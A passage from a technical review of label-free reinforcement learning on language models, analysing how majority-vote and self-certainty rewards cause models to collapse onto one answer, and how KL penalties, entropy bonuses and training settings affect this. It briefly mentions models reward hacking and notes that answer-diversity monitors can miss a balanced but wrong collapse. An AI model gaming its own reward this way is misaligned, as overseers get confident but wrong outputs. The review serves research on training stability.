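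Kwa and colleagues also proved that true utility grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that utility and error are both light-tailed and independent, and that utility has no upper limit. They tested two learned reward models and found rewards consistent with light tails, but they consider independence unlikely to hold in practice.

Neither result applies to votes. A vote reward is never more than 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that bounded rewards rule out the catastrophic case. The favourable theorem doesn't apply either, because the error in a vote depends on whether the response is correct. When the majority is wrong, the reward is too high by 1 for exactly the responses that give the winning answer, and too low by 1 for exactly the correct ones. The exponential formula then shifts probability towards the wrong answer, even though no reward is extreme.

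Among the confidence rewards, only self-certainty has no upper limit. In the earlier example with a vocabulary of four tokens, it was 2.08 when one token had a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. If the reference model has these probabilities at every position and training pushes the three unlikely tokens down to 10⁻¹⁰ each, self-certainty rises to 15.9, and it would keep rising if they fell further. But the KL divergence never exceeds −ln 0.97, about 0.03 nats per position, however small those three probabilities become. Over 1,000 tokens at β = 0.005, the penalty is 0.15, while the reward rises by 13.8. Taken literally, the penalized objective therefore has no maximum at any finite β.

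This shows that the objective is badly posed, but training doesn't follow it exactly. The program treats each self-certainty score as a constant during an update, so it raises the probability of the more confident rollouts and doesn't directly lower the probabilities of unlikely tokens to inflate the score. GRPO also standardizes the scores, so in a group of eight, no advantage can exceed √7 ≈ 2.65, however extreme the raw score. But standardizing also enlarges small differences, so even eight almost equally confident rollouts get full-sized advantages.

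## Theory and experiments on many problems trained together

The formulas for a single problem cannot explain how a model comes to answer 1 to everything, because they treat each problem independently. They predict that the model will converge on each problem's own majority answer. If 500 problems had different majority answers, the model would settle on a different answer for each, and some of those answers would be right and others wrong.

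The vote reward doesn't favour single-answer collapse either. A model that always gives each problem's own majority answer and a model that answers "1" to every problem both earn the full reward on every response. A KL penalty favours the first model, because the penalty for agreeing on an answer is larger the rarer that answer is in the reference. If the policy can take any form, single-answer collapse is therefore never optimal at any β above zero. When training still ends there, the cause must be the path it took, which depends on how an update on one problem changes the model's answers to the others.

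In a language model, training on one prompt greatly changes the outputs on other prompts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports that a small update computed from one prompt changed Qwen3-1.7B-Base's output on that prompt only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as an update computed from a different prompt did. When the Qwen3 models were trained on batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in its output.

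This coupling can help. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts, yet the batch update raised the expected true reward on 82% of them (to first order), because the wrong votes pushed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled. Flipping 20% of the correct rewards at random also left the expected update pointing the right way, with a cosine of about 1 to the true update. When the same fraction was flipped by a rule based on response length, the errors shared a direction and didn't cancel, so the cosine fell to 0.29. At 31%, the update pointed away from the true one. Single-answer collapse requires an error that many prompts share, but voting errors looked like random ones up to step 20, where the measurements end.

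### The number of training problems

The best clue is that collapse depends on how many problems the model trains on. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of the DAPO problems, using the majority-vote reward. Every run had 600 steps of 32 prompts each, so the model saw each problem more often when the subset was smaller.

| Training problems | Passes over the set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
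| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. None of the runs with 32 problems collapsed, while all of those with 512 did. With 32 problems, the voting reward soon approached 1, but the true reward also stayed high.

He and colleagues also compared four different datasets of 8,000 to 56,000 problems, training for one pass over each. The runs on the two largest datasets collapsed, while those on the two smaller ones were still steady or improving. This is weaker evidence than the subset experiment, which held the number of training steps fixed, because one pass over a larger dataset takes more steps.

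Their explanation is that a small set leads to local overfitting, in which the model memorizes its answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. In support, they measured the KL divergence from the initial model, which was 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Their default setup has no KL penalty, so they apparently measured this divergence without penalizing it.

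The formula they give is for whole responses, but 0.057 nats is too small to be a whole-response KL. Full agreement requires a KL of at least −ln p, where p is the winning answer's initial share, so the initial model would already have had to give the winning answers about 94% of the time. The figure is more likely an average per token. For 1,000-token responses, it would then correspond to 57 nats with 32 problems and about 114 with 512. At β = 0.005, the penalty would lower the reward by about 0.29 and 0.57, respectively.

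Stable runs stayed closer to the initial model in these readings, but that doesn't show that holding a run closer would have made it stable, since collapse itself makes a model drift further. The small runs may have stayed close because their votes became unanimous, which left no reward gradient. Runs trained on a single problem took about 50 steps to reach nearly full agreement, so a run that visited each of 32 problems 600 times probably spent much of its time with little left to learn.

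The same reasoning suggests that training directly on a small test set should be safe, and He and colleagues tried this with the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 mathematics competition. Both the voting reward and the true reward rose and then levelled off, and accuracy improved on these problems and on AIME 2024, which was not in the training set. In a run on the full DAPO set with the same batch size of 40, performance rose and then fell.

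However, a model trained on a small set of problems can still be inaccurate. If the problems are so hard that most of the model's initial majority answers are wrong, single-problem theory predicts that it will converge on wrong answers to most of them, even without single-answer collapse.

The difference between these two failures may also resolve a conflict over repeating prompts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* recommends fresh and varied prompts because errors may accumulate when a model revisits the same ones. Yet in He and colleagues' experiments, the most repetitive runs were the stable ones. Repetition can entrench a wrong answer to one problem and still keep the model from giving that answer to every problem, because each problem reaches its own consensus before training on the others can change its answer. A recent theory puts this idea in mathematical form.

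### A model with one shared parameter

Peize Ding's *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* starts with a problem that has two possible answers, + and −. The model answers + with probability p, and its preference is the logit z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when the answers are equally likely. Each time the program visits the problem, it draws three samples and rewards those that match the majority vote. It uses REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which multiplies each sample's gradient by its reward.

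The average push on the logit is p(1 − p) times a difference between two probabilities. One is the chance that + wins the vote given that one of the samples is +. This happens unless both other samples are −, so the chance is 1 − (1 − p)². The other is the corresponding chance for −, which is 1 − p². Subtracting gives 2p − 1, and the push is

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

F is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it, so each problem moves towards its current majority answer, as in the single-problem theory. This sharpening weakens as p approaches 0 or 1.

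Ding then connects N problems by giving the logit of problem i two parts:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all of them, and λ sets how strongly v affects each logit. In a language model, v could stand for a preference for short answers, for a particular number, or for anything else that moves every answer in the same way. With learning rate η, the average movement of each logit is

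dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · ⟨F⟩

where ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all problems. The first term is the problem's own sharpening. It carries a factor of 1/N because the program visits each problem on only a fraction of its steps. The second term comes from v, which receives a push on every step, whichever problems are in the batch.

If half the problems lean towards + and half towards − by the same amount, ⟨F⟩ is zero and v doesn't move. But sampling noise will shift v slightly, and whether that shift grows or shrinks depends on how confident the model is. Suppose p is 0.6 on half the problems and 0.4 on the rest, and a small shift adds 0.1 to every logit. The push from the + problems strengthens from 0.048 to 0.058, and the push from the − problems weakens from −0.048 to −0.037. The average push is +0.011, in the direction of the shift, so the shift grows. If the probabilities are 0.9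 and 0.1 instead, the same shift weakens the push from the + problems and strengthens the push from the − problems, so the average is about −0.004 and the shift shrinks.

The boundary is where F stops rising with z. Its slope is

F′(z) = p(1 − p) · (1/2 − 6(p − 1/2)²)

which is positive for |z| < ln(2 + √3) ≈ 1.32, or p between 0.21 and 0.79. Ding calls this the unstable window. Inside it, undecided problems amplify any common bias, and outside it, confident problems suppress it.

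Problems don't stay in the window, because sharpening carries them out. Whether the common shift w has time to overturn any answers is therefore a race. Write a for the distance of the logits from zero, which is the same for every problem. It grows at the rate (η/N) · F(a), while ln w grows at the rate ηλ² · F′(a). Dividing one by the other eliminates time:

d(ln w)/da = λ²N · F′(a)/F(a)

Integrating from the initial distance a₀ to the edge of the window gives the total growth of ln w:

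Λ = λ²N · ln(F_max/F(a₀))

F_max ≈ 0.096 is the value of F at the edge. More problems mean slower sharpening, but they don't slow the shift, so Λ is proportional to N. If the noise starts the shift at size δ, collapse sets in once the growth factor e^Λ reaches about 1/δ. The critical number of problems is therefore

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln(F_max/F(a₀)))

When a₀ = 0.5, the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time. With this a₀ and λ = 0.1, the shift roughly doubles before the problems leave the window if there are 128 problems. It grows 14-fold with 512 problems and about 37,000-fold with 2,048.

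### Simulations and a small Transformer

Ding simulated this system with real sampling, voting and minibatches, starting from a majority that was correct on 80% of problems. In runs that collapsed, the voting reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance. At λ = 0.1 and a₀ = 0.5 the transition was at 536 problems, and across the couplings and confidences it occurred at Λ ≈ 2.6. He and colleagues found a transition nearby, between 128 and 512 problems, but the similarity is not evidence for the theory because λ is a free choice in the simulation and nobody has measured it in a language model.

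The stronger evidence is in how the threshold moved:

- Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered it from 5,750 problems to 60, close to the predicted proportionality to 1/λ².
- Raising the initial confidence a₀ from 0.15 to 1.1 increased it from 189 to 8,740.
- A 16-fold increase in batch size, at a fixed learning rate, only about doubled it.

With three samples per vote, GRPO had nearly the same threshold as REINFORCE. With 16 samples, GRPO's threshold rose to 1,557 problems. No model that started outside the window collapsed, even when the simulation ran ten times longer. Runs with fewer problems than the threshold also stayed stable in the longer simulation, because their problems had already left the window. In this simulation, anything that keeps the shift small early on prevents collapse permanently.

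A real network has many shared parameters, and some of them help prevent collapse. If sharpening one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to others, the whole set of problems leaves the window sooner. Ding adds a term for this protective coupling, and when the coupling is strong enough, collapse does not occur however many problems are trained together.

Ding tested the theory on a two-layer Transformer that receives six digits and decides whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. The network trained briefly on correct answers, then on its own votes. One version failed in the familiar way, giving the same answer to every input while its voting reward rose to nearly 1. With one of the starting networks, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more.

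In a second version, Ding removed the shared direction. The network computed its score for the original digits and for the digits with the two halves exchanged, then subtracted one from the other, which cancels any bias that raises both scores equally. This version never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding restored a common bias at least as strong as the network's effect on its own problem, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. These results are direct causal evidence that, in this network, single-answer collapse needs a parameter that moves all answers together.

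The theory was much less successful at predicting individual outcomes from the initial network. Ding's best predictor agreed with the majority result in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The predictor ranked the runs by risk fairly well but underestimated how often they collapsed.

Ding did not test pretrained language models. The nearest test is in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, which used 7,500 mathematics problems. Under majority voting, the number of different final answers in a batch fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed. The paper's remedy blocks the gradient on the tokens of the final answer, so training can't directly make a popular answer more likely everywhere. With this remedy, training remained stable on all three models tested. This fits the theory, but the method also replaces the 0-or-1 reward with each answer's share of the vote and adds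 a reward for correct formatting, so the stability can't be attributed to the blocked gradient alone.

### Balanced answers without accuracy

To keep the answers from all drifting to one side, Ding added a bonus proportional to the entropy of the average answer in each batch. The bonus is largest when half the answers are + and half are −, and it still lets the model become certain about individual problems. In the theory, a bonus weight above 1/2 damps the common shift at every level of confidence.

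In the simulations, no run with up to 8,192 problems collapsed when the bonus had a weight of 0.5 or more, and accuracy stayed near its starting level. In the Transformer, seven of eight runs without the bonus ended up giving the same answer to every input, while none of the 24 runs with weights of 0.5 or more did. But accuracy in those 24 runs still fell to chance. The network had become confident in an arbitrary rule that assigned + to about half the inputs and had little to do with the sums.

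This is because a network has other shared directions besides the uniform one. Some move one group of problems towards + and another towards −, which leaves the average unchanged, so the bonus doesn't resist them. They are unstable in the same way, and once the bonus damps the uniform shift, the strongest of them dominates. Any monitor that only checks whether a model's answers remain varied would miss this failure.

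### Adding a KL penalty to the model

Ding reports no experiments with a KL penalty to a reference model in the main text or appendices. The calculation below adds the penalty to the paper's equations, so its results are not the paper's findings.

Let z₀ be a problem's initial logit. Differentiating the KL divergence between the current and initial answer distributions gives p(1 − p)(z − z₀), so the penalty contributes −βp(1 − p)(z − z₀) to the push on each logit. The total push is

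F_β(z) = p(1 − p) · [(2p − 1) − β(z − z₀)]

At the start of training z equals z₀ and the penalty exerts no force, but it already changes the slope, which becomes

F_β′(z₀) = p(1 − p) · [1/2 − 6(p − 1/2)² − β]

The bracket is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2 − β. If β exceeds 1/2, the slope is negative at every confidence level, and the model damps every small shared shift from the first step. For problems that follow their own sharpening path, the slope also stays negative until reward and penalty balance.

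A smaller β narrows the window but does not close it. Repeating the race with F_β in place of F gives the critical number of problems. The table uses λ = 0.1 and a₀ = 0.5, as before, and assumes that collapse still requires Λ to reach 2.64, the value Ding fitted without a penalty.

| β | Λ divided by λ²N | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.514 | 514 |
| 0.005 | 0.507 | 521 |
| 0.04 | 0.456 | 578 |
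| 0.1 | 0.367 | 719 |
| 0.25 | 0.142 | about 1,860 |
| 0.41 or more | 0 | no limit |

Intuitor's coefficient for mathematics, 0.005, would raise the critical number by about 1%. *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04 would raise it by about 13%, far less than the difference between 500 and 17,000 problems. The threshold of 1/2 is about 12 times *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient, 100 times Intuitor's and 500 times SRT's.

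A coefficient of 1/2 would still allow learning. A problem that starts with 62% agreement would settle at about 88%. The same holds whether the majority is right or wrong, so the penalty would prevent single-answer collapse in this model but still allow a good deal of wrong consensus. Above 1/2, each problem also has only one resting point, on the side where it started, so even a collapsed population would drift back. At 0.005, a problem pushed to the wrong side would stay there.

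The penalty also has an advantage over the entropy bonus because it pulls every problem back towards its own starting point, and so resists any pattern of change, including one that keeps the answers balanced. In a network whose couplings stay fixed, a β above 1/2 would at first damp all the shared directions, including those where the bonus failed in the Transformer. Nobody appears to have tested this.

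The threshold of 1/2 doesn't carry over to language models, because it depends on how the program computes the update. With three samples per vote, subtracting the group's mean reward multiplies F by 2/3 and lowers the threshold to 1/3. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which multiplies F by √2 overall and raises the threshold to about 0.71. GRPO's form of the penalty has the same slope at the start, so it doesn't change this figure. RLOO, which SRT uses, leaves the threshold at 1/2.

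Taking the vote over more samples also raises the threshold, because the vote then responds more sharply to a small lead. Under REINFORCE the threshold is 3/4 with five samples and about 2.2 with 33. But the penalty on a language model covers the reasoning as well as the answer, so a shift in the answers is penalized at least as much as in the two-answer model. The penalty may be far larger, in which case a smaller β might be enough.

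The most serious obstacle is that a network's couplings change as it learns. In one of Ding's Transformers, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in one pass over the data. In another, the effect of a step on the network's own problem grew 28-fold in one pass and about 100-fold in four. One starting network had an initial growth index of 0.000, so the theory predicted almost no amplification of a shared shift, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. A value of β derived from the initial model could fail in the same way.

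## Experiments that change the strength of the penalty

The most direct test of the penalty is to train the same model on the same data with different values of β. He et al. compared β = 0.005 with no penalty for majority voting and four confidence rewards. Zhao et al. tried four values of β for self-certainty, up to 0.01. In theory, a penalty starts to restrain votes when β is roughly 0.5 or higher, far above the values tested in either study.

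Two other papers help to interpret these sweeps. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained with Intuitor's reward for almost six times as many steps as Zhao and colleagues, always with β = 0.005. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained on votes on mathematics problems without a penalty, and on votes on logic puzzles with β = 0.01.

| Study | Model and data | Reward | β | Where the penalty sits | Length | Outcome |
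|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, DAPO | Majority vote | 0, 0.005 | Probably the loss | One epoch by default, about 270 steps | Collapse about 40 steps later with the penalty, and more variance |
| He and colleagues | Same | Token entropy, average log-probability, sequence probability | 0, 0.005 | Probably the loss | Same | Little change, collapse either way |
| He and colleagues | Same | Self-certainty | 0, 0.005 | Probably the loss | Same | No collapse with the penalty |
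| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | Self-certainty | 0, 0.0001, 0.005, 0.01 | Loss | 58 steps | No collapse at any value |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-Base (1.7B, 4B, 8B) and Phi-4-mini, DAPO | Majority vote | 0 | None | Two epochs, about 540 steps | Collapse |
| Wang and colleagues | Same models, logic puzzles | Majority vote | 0.01 | Loss | Three epochs, about 210 steps | Same pattern as in mathematics |
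| Joarder and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 3B, 7B) and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, MATH | Self-certainty | 0.005 | Loss | 200 to 340 steps | Collapse on Qwen2.5, steady decline on Qwen3 |

Only the first four rows compare values of β with everything else held fixed.

### Majority voting with and without the penalty

By default, He and colleagues train for one pass through the DAPO problems, with 64 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt at temperature 1.0. They changed one setting at a time. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.005 slightly increased early gains, made training more erratic and delayed the collapse by about 40 steps. They concluded that the penalty didn't justify the memory needed for a reference model.

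It is hard to say how large a 40-step delay is in proportion. He and colleagues report from their rollout sweep that runs with the default settings, 8 rollouts and no penalty, stay stable for the whole epoch. The collapse that the penalty postponed must then have come after the first epoch or under other settings, unless "collapse" is used differently in the two passages.

The other settings in the sweep give a better sense of scale:

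| Setting | Result with majority voting |
|---|---|
| Mini-batch of 1 prompt | Collapse within 20 steps |
| Mini-batch of 64 prompts | Most stable |
| 32 rollouts | Collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 rollouts | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 8 rollouts or fewer | Stable for the epoch |
| Temperature 0.6 or 0.8 | Unstable label accuracy |
| Temperature 1.2 | Stable for longer, but a lower peak |
| β = 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later |
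| Most stable settings combined | Collapse around 1,000 steps |

Cutting the number of rollouts from 32 to 16 delayed collapse by about as much as the penalty did. It also halves the compute needed for sampling, whereas the penalty requires running a second model.

The mini-batch effect looks large partly because of how steps are counted. The program makes one update per step with a mini-batch of 64, but 64 updates per step with a mini-batch of 1. Twenty steps can therefore contain 1,280 updates, which is not far from the roughly 1,000 that the most stable combination lasted. He and colleagues attribute the result to stale rewards, because after the first few updates the votes no longer come from the current model. That may be right, but this experiment can't separate staleness from the number of updates, because the two rise together.

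The rollout result is more puzzling. He et al. argue that more rollouts strengthen the majority signal, which speeds up convergence. But in the simulations from *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, GRPO tolerated about three times as many problems before collapse with 16 samples per vote as with three. The simulated problems have only two possible answers and the model has no reasoning to degrade, so the theory may omit whatever makes large groups harmful in a language model.

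The runs with 16 and 32 rollouts also collapsed during the first epoch, before the model had trained on any problem twice. Repeated votes on the same problem can't have caused this, so training on some problems must have damaged the model's answers to others.

The run that combined the most stable settings collapsed after about four epochs. It presumably had no KL penalty, since He and colleagues advise against using one. The run shows that stable settings alone don't prevent collapse, but it doesn't test whether a penalty would have helped over a run of that length.

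The starting model also mattered. In the same setup, a Llama-3.1-8B base model began reward hacking by about step 40, while instruction-tuned and other further-trained Llama models lasted longer. A 3-billion-parameter model from the OctoThinker family lasted about 40 steps longer than the 8-billion-parameter model, roughly as large a difference as the penalty made.

### Confidence rewards and the self-certainty exception

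With three of the four confidence rewards, He and colleagues found that a KL penalty with β = 0.005 neither prevented collapse nor raised accuracy by much. The two entropy-based rewards modestly improved label accuracy, which for a confidence reward is the share of prompts on which the most confident response is correct. By contrast, raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 considerably delayed collapse in these runs.

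Self-certainty was the exception, as its run with a penalty did not collapse. The penalty does not seem to be the reason, because self-certainty also remained stable in the sweeps over mini-batch size and number of rollouts, which had no penalty by default. The model neither collapsed nor improved much at any number of rollouts tested. Self-certainty therefore seems to have avoided collapse because it changes the model slowly in this setup.

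Chen and colleagues also used β = 0.005, for all their methods, but their self-certainty and entropy runs collapsed after an initial gain. Their models included Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which He and colleagues also used. Chen and colleagues trained on MATH instead of DAPO, with a learning rate three times as high (3 × 10⁻⁶). The higher learning rate would explain why they saw collapse within their runs while He and colleagues saw none in an epoch, though the data could also be responsible.

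### Intuitor's four values of β

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, with 128 problems per update and 7 rollouts per problem. All the benchmarks except MATH500 and GSM8K are outside the training domain: LiveCodeBench tests code generation, CRUXEval-O tests output prediction for programs, MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, and AlpacaEval compares the quality of responses to instructions. AlpacaEval scores are win rates in percent, and the others are fractions correct.

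| β | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O | MMLU-Pro | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.673 | 0.544 | 0.093 | 0.236 | 0.377 | 3.72 |
| 0 | 0.809 | 0.598 | 0.081 | 0.390 | 0.359 | 6.77 |
| 0.0001 | 0.793 | 0.616 | 0.090 | 0.364 | 0.354 | 6.79 |
| 0.005 | 0.792 | 0.612 | 0.153 | 0.416 | 0.379 | 7.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.803 | 0.618 | 0.130 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 6.54 |

Zhao and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and performance, with the best accuracy at moderate values of β, the strength of the penalty. They call the penalty a critical safeguard against degeneration. They found that changing β made little difference on the two mathematics benchmarks but mattered a good deal on the code benchmarks.

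A coefficient of 0.0001 is so small that the second and third rows are almost a repeat of the same experiment. The gaps between them, which give a rough idea of the noise, are 1.6 points on GSM8K, 1.8 on MATH500 and 2.6 on CRUXEval-O. None of the differences in mathematics is much larger than these gaps, and on CRUXEval-O β = 0.005 also beats no penalty by 2.6 points.

Two results stand out, on LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro. LiveCodeBench accuracy rose from about 0.09 to 0.153 at β = 0.005 and to 0.130 at β = 0.01, but fell slightly without a penalty. On MMLU-Pro, training without a penalty lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and β = 0.005 prevented the loss. This resembles the forgetting that *APO* found in training without a penalty. The penalty doesn't produce the LiveCodeBench gain by itself, because the same model scored only 0.086 when trained with voting rewards and otherwise identical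 settings.

The ablation offers no evidence about collapse, because no run collapsed. Even the model trained without a penalty scored far higher than the base model on GSM8K, CRUXEval-O and AlpacaEval. The table gives only final scores, so it can't show how stable the training was, and the claimed trade-off with stability needs other evidence.

One of the β values may be misreported. Intuitor's main text gives the default β as 0.005, but its list of hyperparameters gives 0.0005 for the same model. The scores in the row for 0.005 are identical to Intuitor's main results, so that row is the default run. If the list is right, the values tested were 0, 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.01.

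Zhao and colleagues saw collapse with larger models. Their original recipe failed on Qwen2.5-7B almost from the start, as the model solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. They simplified the prompt, sampled more responses and lowered the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶. Their list of hyperparameters also shows a β of 0.01 for these models. Because they changed several things at once, it is unclear what the stronger penalty contributed. They report that the higher learning rate made the 7B model deteriorate after a brief improvement and that the lower rate prevented this, which suggests that lowering the learning rate was the main remedy.

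### Were 58 steps enough?

Joarder and colleagues trained with the same reward, the same dataset and β = 0.005, but for up to 340 steps, nearly six passes over the data. They evaluated every 20 steps.

| Model | Peak on GSM8K | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.9% at step 40 | 22.4% at step 160, 0% from step 200 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.5% at step 40 | Below half its peak by step 280, 0% at step 340 |
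| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% at step 20 | 0% from step 100 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 76.0% at step 40 | 56.6% at step 120, 61.5% at step 200 |

The Intuitor ablation used Qwen2.5-3B and stopped at step 58. In the longer runs, this model passed its peak at step 40 but didn't lose half its accuracy until about step 280. Zhao and colleagues also ran Intuitor on this model for two epochs. Accuracy levelled off near its peak, while accuracy under entropy minimization declined steadily, but two epochs is only about 117 steps, less than half the number before the later collapse.

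Accuracy is also a late sign of collapse. On the 1.5B model, the average entropy of the next-token distribution had fallen from 2.4 nats to 0.08 by step 60, but accuracy on MATH500 peaked at that step, at 51.4%, so a run stopped there would have looked successful. Responses eventually shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100.

The longer runs are harsher than the originals because their learning rate stays high for more steps. Both groups lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve that approaches zero at the planned end of training. The last updates in a 58-step run are therefore tiny, while the learning rate at step 58 of a 340-step run is still above nine tenths of its maximum. The 7B run used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which Zhao and colleagues had already found too high for that model, so its early collapse is weaker evidence about the penalty than the collapses of the smaller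 models.

Joarder and colleagues kept the KL penalty to the initial model at β = 0.005 throughout, and they ran each configuration once. Their results show that this penalty isn't enough to stop three Qwen2.5 models from collapsing when they train on this reward, but not whether the models would have collapsed sooner without it.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the reward led to a gradual decline instead of a crash. This agrees fairly well with He and colleagues, who saw slow degradation on the same model, and suggests that their self-certainty runs did not collapse because of the model and the short schedule.

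### Training without a penalty, and why some runs needed one

Wang and colleagues used no KL penalty in their mathematics experiments. They trained on DAPO for two epochs, with 64 prompts per batch, mini-batches of 32 and 8 rollouts. Accuracy under majority voting rose and then fell quickly on all three Qwen3 models, and the share of correct pseudo-labels was already declining before the sharp drop.

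They then used the answer key only to find the prompts on which the vote was wrong, and gave those prompts zero weight. Training became stable, still without a penalty. This shows that the problem was the wrong labels. A model can move away from its starting point without restraint and stay accurate if the remaining labels are right. Filtering prompts this way isn't a practical remedy, however, because it needs the answers that label-free training is supposed to do without.

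The second set of experiments used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. Wang and colleagues found GRPO unstable on these puzzles without regularization, so they added a penalty with β = 0.01. They report that, as in mathematics, voting fails and masking the wrong votes stabilizes it.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 0.8% on puzzles with three to eight people before training. Training on votes raised this to 3.6% at best, compared with 20.9% for training on true answers. A penalty for moving away from the initial model can't help much when that model gets so few answers right.

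This comparison can't isolate the effect of β because the task varies along with the penalty. It does separate instability caused by self-generated labels from instability with other causes. For example, without a penalty, Phi-4-mini-instruct tended to collapse in mathematics even when GRPO used true answers. A small β may well reduce that ordinary instability without stopping the feedback between the model and its own votes. If so, a report that "training was unstable without KL", even if true, wouldn't show whether the penalty prevents collapse on wrong votes.

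### Why equal values of β are not equal

The same β can stand for very different forces in these experiments, and the estimator of the KL divergence is one reason. Take a response of a single token and let π/π₀ be the token's probability relative to the reference model. The weights with which three common arrangements push down the token's log-probability are, in units of β:

- plain log-ratio in the reward: log(π/π₀)
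- GRPO's estimate in the loss: 1 − π₀/π
- GRPO's estimate in the reward: π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1

The second formula is the derivative of GRPO's estimate with respect to the log-probability. The other two are the penalties themselves, because reinforcement learning multiplies the gradient by the reward. Leaving out the comparison with the rest of the group, they give these values, where a negative number pushes the probability up:

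| Token's probability compared with the reference | Log-ratio in the reward | GRPO's estimate in the loss | GRPO's estimate in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | 4.6 | 0.99 | 3.6 |
| 2 times higher | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 times lower | −0.69 | −1 | 0.31 |
| 100 times lower | −4.6 | −99 | 94 |

In the standard GRPO arrangement (third column), the penalty pushes a token down with a weight of at most β, however common the token has become. This limit matters because in collapse, an answer that used to be rare takes over. With eight rollouts, a winning response gets an advantage of at least 0.38 whenever the vote is not unanimous. On a token that appears only in the winning responses, a penalty with β = 0.005 can offset at most about one seventy-fifth of the push from the vote. To match even the smallest push, β would have to be around 0.38.

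The same arrangement gives large negative weights to tokens that have become rare. A token whose probability has fallen by a factor of 100 gets a weight of −99, so a few such tokens can dominate the penalty's gradient. If He and colleagues used GRPO's usual loss, this could account for some of the extra variance they saw.

The last column describes the combination that SRT uses. Its estimate is never negative, so it lowers the reward both for tokens that have become more common, as intended, and for tokens that have become rarer, which makes them rarer still. A coefficient of 0.001 in this combination doesn't correspond to any single coefficient in the others.

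Reward normalization is the other main reason. Vojnovic and Yun showed that under GRPO, the effective coefficient of a penalty in the loss is β times the standard deviation of the rewards. A β of 0.005 becomes 0.0025 when votes split four to four, and 0.0017 when they split seven to one. If the self-certainty scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05, it becomes 0.00025. A penalty in the reward doesn't change in this way, because the program divides the reward and the penalty by the same number. But subtracting the average log-ratio per token instead of the sum makes the penalty on a 1,000-token response a thousand times weaker at the same β.

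Joarder and colleagues' method adds a voting reward to self-certainty, and its results depended on how the two were scaled. When they summed the raw rewards and normalized the total, self-certainty contributed about ten times as much to the gradient as the votes did, and the votes had almost no influence. Normalizing each reward first raised the peak GSM8K score from 69.4% to 73.0%.

### Larger coefficients with a different reference

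Joarder and colleagues also swept the coefficient of a different penalty, KL-Cov, up to 0.1. KL-Cov selects the 2% of tokens in a batch whose log-probability and advantage are both unusually high or both unusually low, since these tokens contribute most to the loss of entropy. It adds a penalty on these tokens proportional to |log(π/π_old)|, where π_old is the model that generated the batch. Because this reference model changes at every step, KL-Cov limits how fast the model changes. All runs also kept the ordinary KL penalty to the initial model, with a coefficient of 0.005.

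When self-certainty was the only reward, KL-Cov with a coefficient of 0.02 raised GSM8K accuracy at step 160 from 22.4% to 46.2%. Accuracy still fell below 1% after step 200, so KL-Cov delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

The results were much better with both rewards together. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the run without KL-Cov fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. Runs with coefficients of 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.1 stayed stable through step 280, and the 0.05 run was still at 64.9% at step 340, compared with a peak of 73.0%.

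Oddly, a 200-fold change in the coefficient made almost no difference. At 0.0005, the penalty's gradient is about 2,000 times smaller than that of a typical advantage of 1, so the penalty is very unlikely to have kept the run from collapsing. KL-Cov also removes GRPO's clipping for the selected tokens, and the sweep has no run that removes the clipping and sets the coefficient to zero. Without such a run, it isn't clear that the penalty is responsible. The result could also be due to chance, since each setting had only one run.

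### Is the penalty only suited to fixed rewards?

He and colleagues attribute their weak results to using a penalty designed for fixed rewards, whereas label-free rewards change with the model. The reward pushes the model towards certainty while the penalty pulls it back towards the reference, and they think training swings between the two without settling.

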